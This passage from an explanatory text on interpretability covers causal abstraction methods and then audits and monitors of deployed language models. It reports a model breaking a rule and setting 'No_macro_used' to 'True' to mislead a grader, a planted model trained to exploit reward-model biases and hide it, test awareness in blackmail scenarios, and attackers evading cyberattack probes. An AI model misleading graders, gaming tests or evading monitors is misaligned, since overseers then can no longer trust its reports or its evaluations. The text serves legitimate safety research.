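The variable need not sit in particular neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) recounts an experiment on this task in which no set of neurons matched the algorithm, but a rotation of the hidden state was enough to reveal the match. In general, one chooses a reversible map φ, called an alignment map, and computes

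h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base) with some entries replaced by those of φ(h_source))

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method from the dispute between Makelov and Wu, learns a rotation φ that maximizes the accuracy.

### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can pass such tests in networks small enough to search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

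They first looked for circuits, meaning sub-networks that give every correct answer on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in a circuit a logic gate that fit the neuron's activations, and found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also did the reverse, starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network. They tested two of 56 formulas for XOR in this network. Both reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, and their variables could be located in the network in a total of 159 ways. Agreement under interventions is therefore compatible with different accounts of where a variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same point about the theory, which needs an additional condition to tie each variable to its own part of the network.

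The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count separately. XOR is also an easy test to pass because, apart from noise, it has only four possible inputs and so only 16 ordered pairs for an interchange. It is more troubling that two different algorithms passed perfectly in the same network, because interchange interventions are supposed to tell algorithms apart.

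### When any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then under a few assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, that for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

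Roughly, this works because each state identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map φ can recover the input from the state, calculate any variable of the algorithm and write it into a separate entry. After a swap, the entries may form a combination that no real input produces, but the map can send that combination back to whichever state gives the required answer. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce a different state for each input.

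The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as φ. On the matching-pairs task, they reached an interchange accuracy of over 80% for a small network with random weights. They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm for these sentences has one variable, which records the order in which the names recur. Interchange accuracy was 100% at every model size when the weights were random. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, although neither had learned the task.

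The searches failed for an algorithm that copies the first symbol into a variable and then computes the answer. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* compares the theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any object can be said to run almost any program if we may freely choose which physical states count as which program states. The paper notes that the theorem is hardly a problem for someone who only wants to control the network, because it guarantees interventions that make the network behave as the algorithm says. But if every algorithm passes the test, we can't use the test to find out which one the network normally follows.

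### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This gave more sensible results in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the names task, which it began to do after about 3,000 training steps, whereas the most complex maps fitted it almost perfectly from the start of training. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps and also limits how much they may stretch a vector, which prevents them from amplifying a very weak signal.

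The restriction assumes that networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do have some. Sutter and colleagues think there is growing evidence for non-linear representations. They lean towards linear maps in the Pythia case but say they cannot formally justify the preference. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

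Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that simple maps can also mislead. They imagine adding to an English language model a neuron that registers the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Suppose the state consists of this neuron and a number that controls the verb, which is "are" if the number is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1). If we patch the first state by replacing its component along the direction (1, 1)/√2 with the second's, it becomes (0, 2), and the model continues with "are". The patch changes the verb because the direction combines the gender neuron, which has no effect on the output, with the number that controls the verb, so gender appears to control the verb.

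This differs from the copying network of Makelov and colleagues, because the model ordinarily uses the second half of the direction. In this example, patching from one woman to another would expose the mistake, because the verb remains "is" when the supposed rule requires "are". But an inert copy of grammatical number would pass that check. *Parasite Features* reports that DAS found such combinations in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

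### Predicting new cases

The other remedy is to test an alignment on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues did this for the names task, and the learned map's interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in training. A map that has memorised which names go with which states fails such a test, as does a probe that has memorised its athletes. I think this check is too important to be optional, though passing it would not rule out parasites, since a direction that tracks gender should also track it in new sentences.

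Looking at where an explanation fails also helps. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to evaluate formulas of the form "(p and q) or r". They found a place in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange accuracy of about 78%. But the swaps worked mainly among inputs where "p and q" was false, for which the answer is just r. So the state probably held r rather than the final answer.

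The arithmetic supports this. If p, q and r are independent and each is true half the time, swapping r alone gives the wrong result only when the source's r is false (probability 1/2) and "p and q" is true for exactly one of the two inputs (probability 3/8). The expected accuracy is therefore 1 − 3/16, or about 81%, close to the measured accuracy. An accuracy of 78% can thus come from a mislabelled variable as easily as from a noisy but correct one.

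### From toy networks to large models

A failure on a small network refutes the claim that a method always works, but it doesn't show how often the method fails on a large one. Méloux and colleagues found some evidence both for and against the problem shrinking with scale. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn a great many tasks, so they may have fewer rival explanations for each. But in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. That is fair, because language models are known to contain backup routes like those in *The Hydra Effect*.

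The results on random networks come from actual language models, although the largest, at 6.9 billion parameters, is small by current standards. Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks became harder to tell apart as the models grew, which is not reassuring for larger models.

Success on a compiled network carries over less well to trained networks. A method may find variables that a compiler has kept separate but miss them in a trained network, where many concepts share the same directions. Researchers can test methods more realistically by fine-tuning an ordinary model not to reveal a known piece of information, such as the secret word in the Taboo tests of activation oracles. They know the word but not where or how the model stores it, so they can mark an oracle's answer right or wrong but cannot check a proposed mechanism in the same way.

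## Readings of deployed models in audits and monitoring

Developers also read the hidden states of models they release, although nobody has known correct answers to check these readings against. Some readings are part of an audit, in which researchers try to explain a model's odd or worrying behaviour, usually before release. Others are used in a monitor, which checks requests after release and sends an alert when a score crosses a threshold. An audit needs readings that describe the model correctly, while a monitor may only need readings that are predictive.

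### Cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder (NLA) to such transcripts. In the Russian case, the idea that the user's first language was Russian recurred in the NLA's descriptions. The prompt mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts in five languages, the language of the reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model used it, and other foreign languages hardly ever appeared.

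The researchers suspected that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but a response still in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

This is good evidence about where the behaviour came from, but weaker evidence that the model replied in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker. The faulty examples could have produced both the "Russian" in the hidden states and the Russian reply, without the first causing the second. All five transcripts also ended in a switch, so we can't tell from them how often similar descriptions precede an ordinary English reply. These limits hardly mattered for the audit, which needed the reading only as a guide to where to look.

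In the other case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. Deception also appeared in them, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

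They checked the account with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 at the tool's result. This supports the claim that the model precomputed its answer, but it does not test the remark about deception. The graphs also depend on feature labels and estimated effects. A more direct test would be to change the early answer in the hidden state and check whether the model then reports 492.

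A third case, from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, has less support. The model used a macro after being told not to, and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions contained reasoning about how to mislead a grader, which the model never wrote down. The follow-up experiment on rewards for even numbers used Opus 4.6 and an artificial prompt, so it supports the Mythos reading only indirectly.

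### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

Many safety tests are staged. In one of Anthropic's, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair. If the model declines to blackmail him only because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it would behave in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model remarked too often that it was being tested.

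In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of one of its hidden states contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". We can't observe what the model believed, so we can't check the description against it directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that should strengthen or weaken the belief that the scenario was constructed, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

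For each transcript, the researchers took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses. A language model graded each description, and one sign of test awareness was enough to flag the whole transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the grader.

That agreement would not be reassuring on its own. If the grader had an independent 3% chance of wrongly flagging each description, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of transcripts with 50 descriptions and no awareness. The low rates on real traffic are better evidence that it seldom flags descriptions wrongly. The agreement also doesn't show whether the descriptions are true, since it only compares two ways of grading them.

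The first manipulation compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the evaluations, and in seven of these the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was under 1% on conversations from claude.ai.

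The 5% threshold is based on 50 internal coding sessions. The measure flagged two of them, both about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% means little, but the 26% result is harder to explain by chance.

The researchers also steered the model using the difference between its hidden states on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. Adding this vector at every layer raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate on all six.

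Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was. The rate fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The measure can also miss awareness of being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, the model voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the measure flagged. The measure covers only fifty tokens of a response several thousand tokens long, and even the descriptions right next to a voiced suspicion didn't mention one. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

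### Awareness or resemblance

The reading may instead track how much a text resembles a test. A student can recognise an exam question in a textbook without thinking that an exam is in progress. One description counted as awareness, "Consistent with swebench task format", could be a remark about the text's genre. The realistic rewrites remove this resemblance, so the rate should fall under either explanation.

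Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but the steering vector came from a prompt about testing, and the researchers added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. If the descriptions then mention tests more often, that may only show that the NLA can read the vector.

There is some evidence against the alternative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Such traffic can resemble an alignment test, and the rate was low there too. This control doesn't address capability benchmarks, whose format differs from ordinary conversation.

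This problem is well documented for probes. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests, then tested it on texts whose format does not indicate their purpose. The training data for a second probe also included such texts. The table shows the share of each kind of text that each probe classified as evaluation.

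| Text | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe evidently detects the format, since rewriting chat requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect. The second probe looks much better, but it may have learned to recognise the four sources, for example from traces left by the language model that did the rewriting. The opening line of a dialogue may also give no hint that it comes from a benchmark, so the correct answer for it is unclear.

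A probe's scores depend on the wording of the prompts used to build it, as well as their format. Several groups have built a direction for evaluation awareness from prompts that announce a test and prompts that don't, then compared its scores across models to see whether larger models are more aware. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) paired each of six ways of announcing a test with each of six ways of announcing ordinary use, and applied all 36 pairs to the same tasks. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Four models are very few for a correlation, but both signs also occurred in two other model families.

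Noël also examined the prompts on which these studies score their directions. A classifier that only counted words separated tests from real requests with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions whose labels Noël had scrambled, so that they carried no information about evaluation, still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Noël concludes that these scores are poor evidence that models represent being tested, but not that models fail to represent it. A steering vector built from a single pair of prompts, like the one in the Opus 4.6 experiments, may similarly depend on the prompts' wording.

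Heidari and colleagues tested whether probes for test awareness predict when a model mentions being tested, using six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The probes separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but their scores had a correlation below 0.19 with how clearly the model expressed awareness. For four of the models, random directions predicted expressed awareness better. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness, so there was little for the probes to predict. Steering along the probe's direction still raised expressed awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. As in the earlier example of the product of two numbers, a direction can affect the output while barely correlating with it.

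Devbunova's design could also be used on NLAs. If real requests in benchmark format produced as many descriptions of testing as actual benchmarks did, that would be strong evidence against interpreting those descriptions as signs that the model suspects it is being tested.

### An audit with a planted motive

Auditing methods are easier to judge on a model that has been deliberately given a known problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. For instance, the model put chocolate in recipes and avoided telling people to see a doctor.

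The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to report that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models. Listing the habits was not enough. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs yielded features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive that connected them.

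Access to training data changed how much the NLA helped. Agents that could search only the first stage often found the Oxford documents by searching for "reward model", and the NLA didn't help them. It did help agents that could search all stages, because they tended to search the later ones, which didn't contain the documents. The NLA didn't much increase the number of odd habits agents found in either case.

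The NLA's own training text did not include the Oxford documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned them. The motive could therefore have come from the NLA's weights, as Jordan's sport can come from an activation oracle's weights. It would then be evidence of something the target had learned, but not a reading of the hidden state. The output of an NLA for a later layer, made from the same model, did not include reward models, which suggests that the hidden state contributed something.

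A grader based on Opus 4.6 decided whether each audit had succeeded. The researchers tuned its instructions on 22 reports they had graded by hand. They also added a clause giving credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they considered the earlier grader unfair to such evidence. This change could favour NLAs, but even with it, at least 85% of the audits without training data failed.

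### Why a monitor may only need correlation

A monitor has to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, and it can do that without explaining what the hidden states mean. Suppose a probe for hacking requests actually detects the vocabulary of hacker forums. It would not be detecting the user's intent, but it would still work as a monitor as long as attackers use that vocabulary and other people rarely do. Probes also require little extra computation, because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

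The difficulty is that bad requests are rare. Take a probe that detects 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless requests, and suppose that one request in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million requests, 100 are bad and 999,900 are harmless. The probe catches 95 of the bad ones and also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Detecting every bad request would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 0.99%. For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500 harmless requests.

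A second check helps more. If another classifier with the same error rates examined every alarm and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the probe misclassifies a security student's question as an attack, a language model may do the same.

### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind used the findings to deploy such probes in the public versions of Gemini. When choosing a threshold, Kramár, Engels and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

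Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, because training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. The table compares four of these probes with a version of Gemini that is instructed to classify the prompt. The disguised attacks are short requests that another model worked into a story.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
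|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over all tokens. A harmful request of 500 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of code makes up about 0.06% of that average, so it barely changes the score. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this, but a long harmless prompt then has far more chances to contain a high-scoring token. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which handles both cases reasonably well.

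The probe raised a false alarm on 0.7% of short harmless prompts. If one short prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

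### When the inputs or the model change

A correlation can break without anyone trying to break it. On short prompts, where the request made up most of the text, the probe's average score was a good indicator of an attack, but on long prompts it was useless.

Attackers look for inputs on which a probe fails. If the probe detects vocabulary, they can evade it by rewording the request. Rewording should help them less if the probe reads something the network needs to carry out the request, because a prompt that removed that signal would tend to spoil the answer too. Evidence that the network uses what a probe reads is therefore useful even when the probe is only meant to flag requests. It does not guarantee that the probe will resist attack, since the network may be able to compute the same answer another way. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success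 of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Updating the model can also break a probe. Heidari and colleagues used the same method to build a direction for evaluation awareness at each of four training stages of the open Olmo 3 models. The directions from the three later stages were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but their similarity to the direction from the base model was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. A probe might therefore work after one update and fail after the next, so the developer has to test it on fresh examples each time.

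### What developers now report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says the company "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party digest of the Mythos Preview card, describes an automated system for flagging transcripts from reinforcement learning. It also notes that the card counts it as solid evidence when descriptions of hidden states at different positions repeatedly mention the same concept. This seems too generous, since errors can recur too.

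Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use NLAs in future audits to check for unspoken test awareness. NLAs take too much compute for routine monitoring because they generate about 500 tokens for every hidden state. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, warns that Fable's safety classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports a temporarily wider safety margin while the company works on the false alarm rate. Such classifiers don't necessarily read hidden states, but any monitor for rare misuse involves the same trade-off between missing misuse and flagging harmless requests.
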